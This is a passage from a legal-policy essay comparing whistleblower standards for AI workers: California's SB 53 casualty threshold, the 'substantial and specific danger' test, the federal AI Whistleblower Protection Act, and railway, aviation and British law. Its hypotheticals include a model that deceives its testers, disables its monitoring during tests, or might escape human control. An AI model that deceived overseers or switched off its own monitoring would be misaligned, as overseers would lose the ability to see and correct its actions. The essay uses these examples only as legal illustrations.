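A better defence of the threshold may be that the state has few people who can judge these reports. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, and they use the result to argue for hiring experts. Still, an office with few experts could reasonably want them to focus on the most serious warnings. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI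 companies, accepted in *Some Thoughts on SB 53* that nobody wants hundreds of reports about small risks. But it estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were in a position to make such reports.

Supporters also wanted to protect confidential information. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal trade secrets. He said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might abuse it, and that "we also take seriously the concerns of a lot of the frontier labs". This is mainly an argument for limiting who is protected, rather than what they can report. An employee who can report only catastrophic dangers will still have to disclose confidential test results, which are likely to be among the company's most sensitive documents. SB 53 protects confidential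 information more directly by exempting whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from the state's public records law.

Another reason to limit the bill to catastrophic risk was the need to get it passed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative thought the early draft was aimed at "minimizing objection in the legislative process", but supported the bill anyway. Wiener called the final version "very light touch", and his caution is easy to understand after the veto of SB 1047. The Assembly approved the bill by 45 votes to 7.

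It is less clear that the bill needed such a narrow whistleblower provision to succeed. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the March draft, which protected all employees and some contractors, it had received no timely opposition. The full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May. Serious opposition appeared later, after Wiener had added transparency duties for developers. Anthropic's letter of support, which the Assembly committee quotes, contrasts SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and does not mention the casualty threshold. But the March draft had an even higher threshold, so the early votes show only that legislators would accept broad coverage of workers with a threshold, not what would have happened to a bill without one.

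The threshold also failed to win over the bill's main business opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the Assembly committee that protection should remain tied to illegal conduct, and called the words "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective. In a letter reproduced in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching". Parts of that letter address an older draft, but the objection also applies to the enacted law, because a rule with a precise number is still unclear when someone has to apply it to a forecast.

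### Counting the dead in advance

Critics who want broader protection make a similar complaint from the employee's side. LawAI calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and worries that it will discourage people from speaking up. AI risks are new and uncertain, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that a problem that ends in catastrophe may at first "just 'look odd'". To know whether the law protects her from being fired for reporting the problem, a researcher has to estimate how many people it could kill, by what route and in how many incidents.

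An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties, but she does not need to be confident that they will occur. If she estimates between 20 and 200 casualties, she can argue that the upper part of the range is enough. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, therefore overstated the burden when she told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to be able to prove how much damage a risk would cause. As the law is written, an employee who reasonably expected $1 billion in damage does not lose protection merely because the risk turns out to threaten $500 million. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which asked about this case, wanted this stated outright in the law.

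LawAI's other objection is that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be serious enough to report to the government, even if the company was ignoring it, because the statute requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Supporters can reply that every numerical threshold excludes some case just below it. But a legislature does not have to use a number, and this one produces strange results because it applies to the size of the possible disaster without weighing size against likelihood. Suppose one model is certain to kill 49 people and another has a 1% chance of killing 1,000. The expected number of deaths (probability times toll) is 49 for the first and 10 for the second. Yet if a court considers a 1% chance material, the law can protect an employee who reports the second model but not one who reports the first, unless the first would also seriously injure others.

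The 50-person threshold is more likely to exclude dangers whose maximum size is known. A warning about an engineered pathogen will usually meet the threshold, because nobody can say with confidence that an outbreak would stop at 50 people, and the dispute will be about whether the risk is foreseeable. But an employee who can show that a failure would kill all 30 people in a building has no protection under this provision, even though her factual case is stronger than that of someone who fears a pandemic. To be protected, she would have to find a violation of law to report.

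Her silence would also be harder to make up for than it might be in another industry. Ganz and Koch observe that SB 53 does not require companies to report the specifics of a catastrophic risk, or to act on one, before it causes harm. That leaves the warning to an employee who may not be sure whether she is a covered employee or whether the danger she sees counts as catastrophic. Critics also predict that such doubts will lead to long lawsuits.

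### What became of New York's threshold

New York considered a similar provision in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The May 2025 version would have protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a large developer's activities posed a "substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Employees would not have had to work on safety to be protected, and they could have reported their concerns to the company or the state's attorney general. A developer that retaliated could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

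The clause appears to have been removed before the bill became law. In September 2025, the Assembly committee in California still described the RAISE Act as protecting employees and contractors, but it cited an earlier version of the bill. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, the Public Press reported that New York would rely on its existing whistleblower law instead. City & State New York (2025) reported that legislators had agreed to rewrite much of the act in 2026, largely to match California's language. Hochul signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The wiki lists "employee protections for reporting safety concerns" among the act's features, which conflicts with the Public Press's account unless the phrase refers to existing protections.

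The amendment text on the New York State Senate's website closely follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions. New York therefore seems to have adopted California's threshold for companies' duties without applying it to whistleblowers. LawAI described the 50-person threshold as unprecedented in January 2026, and it is uncertain whether any other state enacted one for whistleblowers later that year. An AI worker in New York would rely on an existing state law that protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and sets no minimum number of casualties.

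## The view that reports of any substantial and specific danger should be protected

New York took its phrase from federal law. Congress first protected federal employees who disclosed "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" in 1978, and it kept the wording in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act want similar protection for AI workers in private companies, as do Bullock and Arnold and the AI Whistleblower Initiative. A worker could then report a danger that broke no law, without estimating how many people it might kill, if she could say what the danger was and reasonably believed it was serious.

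### Why supporters chose this phrase

Supporters argue that technology changes faster than the law. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service that launched in 1999. It was unclear at first whether Napster was legal, and by the time courts had ruled on it, new services were using slightly different technology. Lower courts initially held that some of these were lawful, and the Supreme Court did not reverse them until 2005. For much of that time, an employee who wanted to report her company would have had to guess whether it was breaking the law. Napster threatened copyright owners rather than anyone's safety, but courts could take just as long to decide whether a company may release a model that helps people attack hospital computers. In a letter quoted by Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press releases, groups supporting the federal bill wrote that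 past disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

The "substantial and specific danger" standard also avoids the odd results of a fixed number. SB 53's threshold excludes a failure that would kill all 30 people in a building, though most judges would probably consider that danger substantial. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

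Supporters also value the phrase because it is familiar. It has "three decades of interpretive case law behind it", according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group. A lawyer advising an AI worker could therefore look up how judges have treated earlier warnings.

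This is a real advantage over an untested definition, but a limited one. Most of those decisions come from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, and from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that long had sole power to review the board's whistleblower decisions. They concern government workplaces such as prisons, hospitals and police forces. Claims under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go to the Labor Department and then to other federal courts, which would not have to follow those rulings. They probably would follow them, because American courts usually presume that when Congress borrows a phrase with a settled meaning, it intends to keep that meaning. But they would still have to decide how a test developed in cases about problems such as understaffed patrols applies to an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone.

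The phrase "substantial and specific" excludes some warnings, and its supporters accept this. Bullock and Arnold worry that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to their employer's competitors. They think the federal bill avoids this because it protects only reports made to officials or inside the company, and because it includes the words "substantial and specific". As a result, they say, the bill will "for better or worse" probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

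Governor Newsom's expert panel seemed to suggest another way to protect reports of lawful dangers in its draft report, by protecting workers who reported risky conduct that broke their company's own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because each new promise would give employees something else to report. They recommended the federal phrase "substantial and specific danger" instead. SB 53 uses both adjectives but also requires a catastrophic risk, which removes the flexibility that made the phrase attractive.

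### The same phrase in federal, New York and Illinois law

The phrase can widen protection or narrow it, depending on the words around it. New York's law has done both.

Before 26 January 2022, section 740 of the New York Labor Law protected private-sector workers only if they reported a violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to the public, so reports of less dangerous violations were unprotected. (It dealt with health care fraud separately.) In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), the state's highest court held that the violation also had to be real, so a reasonable but mistaken belief was not enough.

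Since the 2022 amendment, a worker is protected for reporting either a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger, and in both cases she needs only a reasonable belief. Reports of law-breaking were previously protected only if they involved such a danger, which is now a separate ground for protection even when no law is broken.

Illinois made a similar change in January 2025, though with a different belief standard. Its Whistleblower Act, quoted in Bullock and Arnold's comments, protects a worker with a "good faith belief" that her employer's conduct "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Illinois is therefore an exception, along with the one Sayidali and colleagues name, New York, among states that mostly protect only reports of law-breaking.

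| Law | Danger the worker may report | What she must believe | Must the danger involve law-breaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal employees only) | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reasonable belief | No |
| New York section 740, before 2022 | A violation that creates such a danger | Belief was not enough, because the violation had to be real | Yes |
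| New York section 740, since 2022 | Such a danger, arising from the employer's activity, policy or practice | Reasonable belief | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, since 2025 | Such a danger to the public or to employees | Good-faith belief | No |

Under New York's old law, the technician who misjudged the ammonia tank would probably have lost, because the tank was sound and the company had broken no rule. The current New York law protects her if she had no reason to doubt the gauge. If she had walked past a notice saying the gauge was out of order, she would probably lose in New York but could still win in Illinois, provided the court believed she was sincere. A careless mistake can make a court doubt a worker's sincerity, so the two standards may differ less in practice than on paper.

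For federal employees, a belief is reasonable under the statute if a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion, given the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out. If the same test applied inside an AI company, a researcher who saw an alarming test result but didn't open the linked page describing the fix might be judged as if she had read it.

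New York also generally requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, so that the employer has a chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in some circumstances, including when she reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.

### How judges decide whether a danger is substantial and specific

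The leading case involved Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, who told the *Washington Post* in December 2003 that her force had too few officers. The paper reported her as saying that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department took her off duty and dismissed her the following year.

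The case, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, reached the Federal Circuit twice. In 2008 the court ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board had wrongly applied a rule for reports of gross mismanagement to a report of danger. Under that rule, a report is not protected if reasonable people could disagree about whether the agency's decision was wrong. This ruling may be the most useful part of the litigation for AI workers, because experts disagree about nearly every serious risk from AI. If a report lost protection whenever informed people disagreed with it, an employer could defeat most claims by finding a respectable scientist who was less worried.

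In 2010 the court set out three factors for judging whether a danger is substantial and specific:

1. **Likelihood.** A danger that would cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.
2. **Timing.** A harm likely to occur soon counts for much more than one likely to occur only in the distant future.
3. **Nature of the harm.** The court considers how serious the consequences would be.

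According to the court, likelihood and timing affect whether a danger is *specific*, and the nature of the harm affects whether it is *substantial*. A worker therefore cannot satisfy the test merely by describing a terrible outcome. The court's usage differs slightly from ordinary English, in which a very unlikely danger might seem insubstantial rather than unspecific.

Chambers's warning about the parkway met the test. She identified a particular road and a particular shortage of officers, accidents were already increasing, and car crashes can kill people. She did not have to predict how many people would die.

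The Federal Circuit had reached the opposite result in *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a psychologist at a federal prison camp had complained about its arrangements for watching suicidal inmates. The court found the danger too speculative to qualify, though suicide is as grave a harm as a fatal crash. The two cases differ mainly in the evidence that the danger would lead to harm, since Chambers could point to accidents that were already happening.

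### Applying the test to a danger from AI

AI workers will often have no past accidents to cite as evidence, because the model is new and a warning is most useful before an accident happens. They will have to show how likely harm is in some other way, usually with test results.

In Bullock and Arnold's example of the model that could attack critical infrastructure, tests have revealed the danger and employees think the safeguards are easy to evade. If the company is about to offer the model to millions of people, an employee who reported this to the government would have a good chance of protection under the phrase "substantial and specific danger". The failure of a power grid is plainly serious, and the release makes the harm imminent. A sceptical judge might note that no attack can happen until someone obtains the model, gets past the safeguards and chooses to attack, but it takes little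 speculation to suppose that one person among millions will try.

A second researcher has noticed that a model sometimes deceives its testers. She fears that later models will deceive more skilfully, and that one of them will escape human control within several years. This harm would be far greater than a power cut, but it is further away and depends on developments that nobody can confidently predict. Her claim would probably fail on likelihood and timing. A narrower report would be stronger, for example that the current model had disabled its monitoring during tests and that the company planned to give it access to customers' systems next month.

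The rulings give less guidance on dangers that are unlikely but very severe. Suppose a researcher has good evidence that a model has a 1% chance of causing an outbreak that would kill 1,000 people. A court could require a minimum likelihood, decide that 1% falls below it, and never consider the number of deaths. Or it could weigh the severity of the outbreak against its low probability. The second approach makes more sense, since people routinely take precautions against disasters with much less than a 1% chance of happening, but *Chambers* gives no formula for weighing the factors.

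Timing poses a similar difficulty. A danger might be years away when a worker notices it, even if the decision that makes it hard to avoid is due next week. For instance, a company that publishes a model's weights cannot later retrieve every copy. The worker should stress the date of the decision, but a court could still focus on when people would be hurt.

The test therefore favours workers who can describe a mechanism, a measurement and a date. "The company is reckless about biological weapons" will probably fail, even if true. A worker has a much better chance with a report that a model gave usable advice on a dangerous step in most trials and will go on sale with the same safeguards. The test may exclude some accurate warnings from people who sense a problem before they can explain it, but it gives whoever receives the report something to check.

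### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard to private AI companies. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa, introduced it. Grassley had written to OpenAI's chief executive the year before about the company's allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements, according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from his office.

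The U.S. Senate bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors of any business engaged in commerce. It has no computing threshold like SB 53's and does not require workers to have safety responsibilities. They may report either an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. Technology counts as emerging if it is at least comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse. This part of the bill contains no harm qualifier, so an engineer who discovers that dozens of people share one password to the server holding a frontier model's weights could report it without showing that a thief would do anything dangerous with the weights.

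A company's deliberate decision to publish its weights is probably not a "failure or lapse in security" under this definition. Because the definition covers technology acquired "by a person", it also seems to exclude a model that copies itself to an outside computer, unless the same weakness would also let a human thief in. An employee worried about a model escaping on its own would have to rely on the other definition.

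The other definition, that of an AI violation, has two branches. The first covers any breach of federal law that is related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. It does not cover breaches of state law, which Gitau and colleagues consider a serious omission because most new AI regulation has come from the states. This branch would not protect a contractor who discovered that a developer had hidden a safety incident in breach of SB 53, and neither would California's section 1102.5, which excludes contractors.

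The second branch covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose to public safety, public health, or national security". The danger clauses in the Whistleblower Protection Act and the New York and Illinois laws do not include national security. Its inclusion here could help an employee who discovers that a model gives a foreign government useful intelligence without directly endangering anyone's health. The word "may" also suits AI because its dangers are uncertain, though the danger must still be substantial and specific.

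The bill does not require the failure to be the employer's own, which could help people at outside organisations that test models for AI companies. A tester's employer could not lawfully fire her for telling a regulator about an AI company's failure. But Gitau and colleagues point out that she usually has no employment relationship with the company whose model she examines, so the bill would not stop that company from punishing her, for example by ending her access.

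Under the bill, workers may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress, or to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press, so an AI worker who gave her warning to a newspaper, as Chambers did, would have no claim under it. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

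A worker who wins would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force her into arbitration first. But the filing deadlines are confusing. The bill sets a general limit of six years for lawsuits, with some exceptions, but a worker can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department and waiting 180 days. That complaint follows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allow only 90 days to file, so a worker who relied on the six-year limit could lose her case by complaining too late.

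### The added words "failure to appropriately respond"

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures of a danger, whereas the AI bill protects disclosures of a failure to respond appropriately to one. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, call the added words unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to remove them. They make three objections.

The first is that a worker would have to prove both that the danger was substantial and specific and that the response was inadequate. The second is that neither the bill nor federal whistleblower law defines an "appropriate response" clearly. The bill gives no definition, the term has no settled meaning in federal law, and Gitau and colleagues expect courts to take years to supply one. Workers and their lawyers would have to guess in the meantime, which largely defeats the purpose of borrowing a familiar phrase.

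Third, they object that the words let the employer use its own conduct as a defence. Suppose an employee warns that a model can help design a pathogen. The company adds a filter that users can evade by misspelling a few words, and fires her when she complains to a regulator. In court it argues that it responded appropriately, so she had no AI violation to report. She would then have to show why the filter was inadequate, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

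The bill's belief standard answers part of this criticism. It protects reports of conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so the employee would only have to show that someone with her knowledge could reasonably have thought the filter was inadequate. Her report would be protected even if the company had secretly fixed the problem, provided she could not easily have known about the fix. Gitau and colleagues therefore overstate the burden when they write that she must "establish" the inadequacy of the response. But she would still have to justify two beliefs, while a federal employee has to justify only one.

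The wording also creates a problem with timing. A tester might discover that a model can disable a hospital's computers, tell her manager at once, and be fired the next day to keep the release on schedule. When she reported the danger, the company had not yet failed to respond, because nobody else there knew about it. She could argue that releasing the model without adequate tests was itself a failure to respond, or that the company was already ignoring a wider danger. But on a literal reading, the bill protects reports of failures, and she reported only a danger. An employee who waited until the company had ignored the problem would be in a stronger legal position than one who raised it immediately, which is the opposite of what a safety law should encourage.

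The bill's supporters do not seem to have answered these objections directly. Bullock and Arnold mention the clause without criticising it, but they wrote a year before Gitau and colleagues published their analysis. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that the clause "may have been a benign drafting choice".

There is a plausible argument for the words. Developers test their models to find dangerous abilities, so discovering one may show that the company is doing its job. Whistleblower laws usually concern misconduct, and the bill uses that word when it describes which colleagues may receive a report. A legislature might reasonably want regulators to hear about companies that ignore dangers, but not about every problem a company finds and fixes.

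This argument has some force for reports to the government, but hardly any for reports inside a company. An employer has no good reason to punish someone for pointing out a danger, even if another team is already dealing with it. Congress could apply the added words only to outside reports, but removing them, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would be simpler and would bring the bill closer to wording courts already know.

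### The bill and the defence-bill amendment

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and by the spring of 2026 it had made no recorded progress in the U.S. Senate. He and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, then tried to attach its provisions to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress treats as essential and passes nearly every year. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their proposal, Senate Amendment 6115, among more than 230 amendments on 24 June. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", meaning senators had not yet considered it but could call it up for debate later.

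Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as "nearly identical" to those in the bill. They also praise the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, though the bill already covers both. If their description is accurate, the amendment probably keeps the words "failure to appropriately respond", and the objections to those words apply to it too.

In July, Senate Democrats held up the defence bill, and the amendment with it, because they opposed the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, as reported in CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

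On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which they described as a product of the version the committee approved on 16 June and the version the House passed on 22 July. Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment eight days after the committee finished its version, so the whistleblower provision could have reached the negotiated text only if the House had passed something similar or the negotiators had added it. The committee's announcement mentions neither. The House released its own text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not yet resolved all their disagreements.

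## The view that safety reports need no minimum level of harm

The broadest position sets no minimum level of harm. The law would protect a worker who reported a safety problem, whether it might kill thousands of people or give a colleague a headache, as long as she sincerely believed the problem existed. A stricter version would require her belief to be reasonable. Many whistleblower laws already protect reports of law-breaking without requiring a minimum level of harm.

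### Why the reporter should not have to measure the harm

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds an eleven-minute gap in the log of what a model did overnight. A script may have crashed, or the model may have switched off its own monitoring, which would be far more serious. The engineer cannot tell which, because another team controls the systems that would show it. If the law protects only reports of a substantial and specific danger, she does not yet have enough evidence for a protected report. She may decide to keep quiet, or to search systems she has no permission to open. A law with no minimum level of harm would protect her if she reported the gap that morning.

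A harm qualifier requires whistleblowers to estimate the harm they suspect before the investigation needed to make that estimate. They are also badly placed to make it, since the employer has the data and the specialists. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025) that confusion about what counts as a real safety concern adds to the risks AI workers take when they speak up, and so discourages them.

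A small fault can also be a sign of a large one. Skipping one test on a minor feature may endanger nobody, but it may show that managers skip tests whenever a deadline is close. Under a harm threshold, a report about the skipped test is judged only by the damage that skipping that one test could do.

Defenders of the "substantial and specific danger" standard can reply that a worker needs only a reasonable belief that such a danger exists. This helps someone who already has a theory of how people would get hurt, but it helps less for the engineer with the log, who does not believe there is a serious danger and only thinks somebody should check. Without a minimum level of harm, she would still have to believe that an unexplained gap in monitoring is itself a safety problem, which is easy to believe.

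### Who holds this view about AI

The 2024 open letter comes close to this view because it set no minimum level of harm, but it was a request for commitments from companies, not a proposal for a statute. Other advocates hold the view only in part.

Sophie Luskin, a Princeton researcher writing in Tech Policy Press, wants AI workers to have ways to report "even potential violations, instances of misconduct and safety issues". On its own, that wording sets no minimum level of harm. But Luskin also recommends the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which she describes as requiring only good faith. The bill in fact requires a reasonable belief and, where no federal law has been broken, usually a substantial and specific danger. She seems to object more to SB 53's numerical thresholds than to harm qualifiers in general.

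Wilson and colleagues would forbid AI companies to stop workers from telling the government about a "significant risk to public welfare", an illegal act or a breach of the company's public commitments. Only the first category requires a risk of harm. If a company had promised to test every model for a month and then tested one for three weeks, an employee could report the broken promise without claiming that the missing week endangered anyone. Like protection based on company policies, this rule would give companies a reason to promise less. Wilson and colleagues also endorse the federal bill, which has no category for broken commitments but does protect reports of security lapses without requiring a minimum level of harm.

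In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg complain that SB 53 does not cover biased hiring algorithms, the energy costs of data centres or damage to children's mental health. They also support the federal bill, although it would not fully cover these examples. Rising electricity bills are unlikely to count as a danger to public safety, so the bill would probably protect a report about them only if someone had broken federal law.

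Bullock and Arnold pointed Governor Newsom's expert panel to a railway statute that comes close to setting no minimum level of harm for safety reports, though they do not hold this view themselves.

### Railways: sincere belief is enough

The Federal Railroad Safety Act forbids railways from punishing an employee for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Federal Railroad Safety Act* (2019) states that the employee does not have to think that the condition breaks any law or that it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. It gives the example of a cleaner who thinks he has seen bed bugs in a sleeping car.

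For years it was unclear whether the employee's belief also had to be reasonable. The Second Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on the question, in *Ziparo v. CSX Transp., Inc.* (2021). Cody Ziparo was a conductor at a CSX freight yard in Watertown, New York. In early 2016 two supervisors began pressing him to mark unfinished jobs as complete in a computer system, because the figures affected their bonuses. The system had no safety function. Ziparo complained to the supervisors, and then in May to the company's ethics hotline, that the pressure itself was dangerous because it left crews stressed and distracted.

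In June a train hit a track switch that was set the wrong way. If the train had been travelling in the other direction, it could have run into parked cars. CSX fired Ziparo after concluding that he had left the switch in that position, which he disputed. CSX then finished investigating his complaint, found that he was right about the supervisors, and reprimanded them.

The trial judge granted CSX summary judgment because he thought no reasonable jury could call Ziparo's stress a hazardous condition, and that the phrase covered only physical conditions anyway. The Second Circuit rejected both points. Other parts of the act protect a worker who "reasonably believes" something, and the judges presumed that Congress had deliberately left those words out of the clause on reporting hazards. They also thought it sensible that the act requires more of workers whose actions burden the railway more.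 An employee who refuses to work must show that a reasonable person would have seen an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and no time to remove it without refusing. An employee who only reports a hazard to the railway causes "no meaningful costs", even if she is mistaken.

The act also requires a reasonable belief from workers who report a violation, but not from those who report a hazard. California law, by contrast, makes lawful dangers much harder to report than violations.

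Before the Second Circuit ruled, every federal trial court in its area that had considered the clause had required a reasonable belief, as had some elsewhere. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board had also required one, according to OSHA's 2019 guidance, which predates Ziparo's appeal. The Second Circuit thought the trial courts had borrowed the requirement from statutes with different wording, such as Sarbanes-Oxley.

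Six weeks later, in *Daniel Monohon v. BNSF Railway Company* (2021), the Eighth Circuit reached the same conclusion as the Second Circuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* (2022) notes a possible tension with a 2018 ruling from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. That ruling concerned a neighbouring clause that protects workers who refuse to break a safety rule. The worker's belief in that case was both sincere and reasonable, and the majority did not clearly decide whether it had to be both. Neither 2021 ruling binds courts outside its circuit.

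When Congress passed the railway clause, it also passed a public transport law that protects reports of hazards without mentioning good faith. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law therefore appears to give transit workers broader protection than railway workers.

### Aviation: no minimum harm, but a rule must be at stake

The main aviation whistleblower law, known as AIR21, protects workers who provide information about an actual or alleged violation of a federal aviation order, regulation or standard, or of another federal law on air safety. This is narrower than the description by Wilson and colleagues, who say it protects people who raise air safety concerns with their employer or the federal government. The violation can be as small as a missing signature in a maintenance record. The worker's belief must be reasonable as well as sincere, and the Labor Department's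 Administrative Review Board considers both, as it did in *Mazenko v. Pegasus Aircraft Management* (2024).

In aviation, requiring a report to concern a violation excludes few serious concerns, because a mechanic worried about a loose panel can usually find a maintenance standard that covers it. AI engineers usually have no such standard to cite when they are worried about a weak safeguard. A legislature that copied AIR21 for AI would therefore in practice adopt the view that only reports of law-breaking deserve protection.

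### Britain: danger to anyone, if it is likely

British law lists six kinds of wrongdoing that a worker may report. According to IBB Law's *Whistleblowing*, one covers past and present danger to the health or safety of "any individual", and cases where somebody is "likely to be endangered". The statute sets no minimum severity, and danger to one person is enough even if nobody has broken a law.

The law does require a minimum likelihood, at least for future dangers. The best-known ruling on the word "likely" is *Kraus v Penna*, from 2003. Mr Kraus, a consultant for Penna, was helping another company, Syltone, with a reorganisation and redundancies. He said he lost the contract after warning that the programme might break the law, according to Casemine's *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor*. The appeal tribunal ruled against him because it read "likely" as "more probable than not", and he had warned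 only that Syltone *could* break the law.

The tribunal also held that the legal obligation in question had to exist. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), holding that the worker's belief had to be reasonable but not necessarily correct, as Personnel Today reported. That ruling dealt with mistakes about the law, so the strict reading of "likely" probably still stands.

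For AI, this could produce the reverse of SB 53. An electrician who thinks a faulty cabinet in a data centre will probably give someone a shock has a good claim in Britain. A researcher who thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing an outbreak that would kill 1,000 people may not, since the outbreak is improbable. But the statute's test is whether somebody is likely to be *endangered*, not hurt, and she could argue that releasing the model endangers people straight away, whatever the odds of an outbreak. *Kraus* concerned a breach of the law and did not settle that point.

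Since June 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this test because employees were using whistleblower claims to pursue private disputes about their own contracts, as Addleshaw Goddard's *whistleblowing court of appeal provides guidance on the public interest test* explains. Under the same reform, good faith now affects only how much compensation a worker receives.

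The Court of Appeal explained the new test in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017). Mr Nurmohamed, a manager at an estate agency, said that the company was manipulating its accounts in a way that reduced the bonuses of about 100 senior managers, including his own. The employment tribunal accepted that he reasonably believed his disclosure was in the public interest, even though the dispute looked like a private one about pay, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The judges refused to set a minimum number of people who must be affected. They considered how many people the wrongdoing affected, which of their interests it damaged and how badly, whether it was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer was.

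The size of the harm is therefore still one consideration among several, and a danger to a single person's life would probably pass the public interest test because the interest is so important. The worker does not have to be motivated by the public interest. In February 2026 an appeal judge overturned a decision that had confused motive with belief. According to Solicitors Journal's *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited*, a tribunal must first ask whether the worker genuinely believed that her disclosure was in the public interest, and then whether that belief was reasonable for someone in her position.

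### The limits that remain

All three laws lack a threshold for the size of the harm, yet each of them excludes some reports.

| Law | Subject of the report | What the worker must believe | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railway law, hazard clause | A hazard connected with railway work that the railway can control | Sincere belief, according to two appeals courts | Not specified |
| US aviation law | A possible violation of federal air-safety rules | Sincere and reasonable belief | The employer or the federal government |
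| British law, health or safety category | Past, present or likely danger to any individual | Reasonable belief, about both the danger and the public interest | The employer, or regulators and others on stricter conditions |

The railway clause doesn't restrict who can receive a report, and this matters for AI. When the Second Circuit said that a mistaken report does almost no damage, it was discussing reports to the railway itself. A mistaken report to an outsider can damage an AI company much more if it contains test results or details of how a model works. British law addresses this problem by setting stricter conditions for reports that go further from the employer. For example, a worker who reports to a regulator must reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true, but this condition doesn't apply when she reports to her employer. An AI law could set similar conditions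 without requiring a minimum level of harm.

### When a disagreement becomes a safety report

Employers object that a law this broad would protect ordinary workplace disagreements. The risk is real in an AI company, where staff can present a disagreement about training data, the choice of tests or a release date as a safety concern. An employee who lost such an argument and later received a poor review could claim that the company retaliated against her for a protected disclosure.

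BNSF, a freight railway, made this objection in the case of Daniel Monohon, who inspected track in Iowa from a pickup truck that could run on rails. In 2012, after two inspectors without seatbelts had crashed into trains and one had died, his manager reminded the staff to buckle up. Monohon said he thought the rule was unsafe because a belt could stop him from jumping clear of an oncoming train. The next day a supervisor found him without his belt. Monohon fastened it when asked but repeated his worry, and BNSF fired him for the violation and for insubordination. BNSF argued that if the law protected Monohon, a worker who disliked hard hats could sue whenever the company disciplined him for not wearing one.

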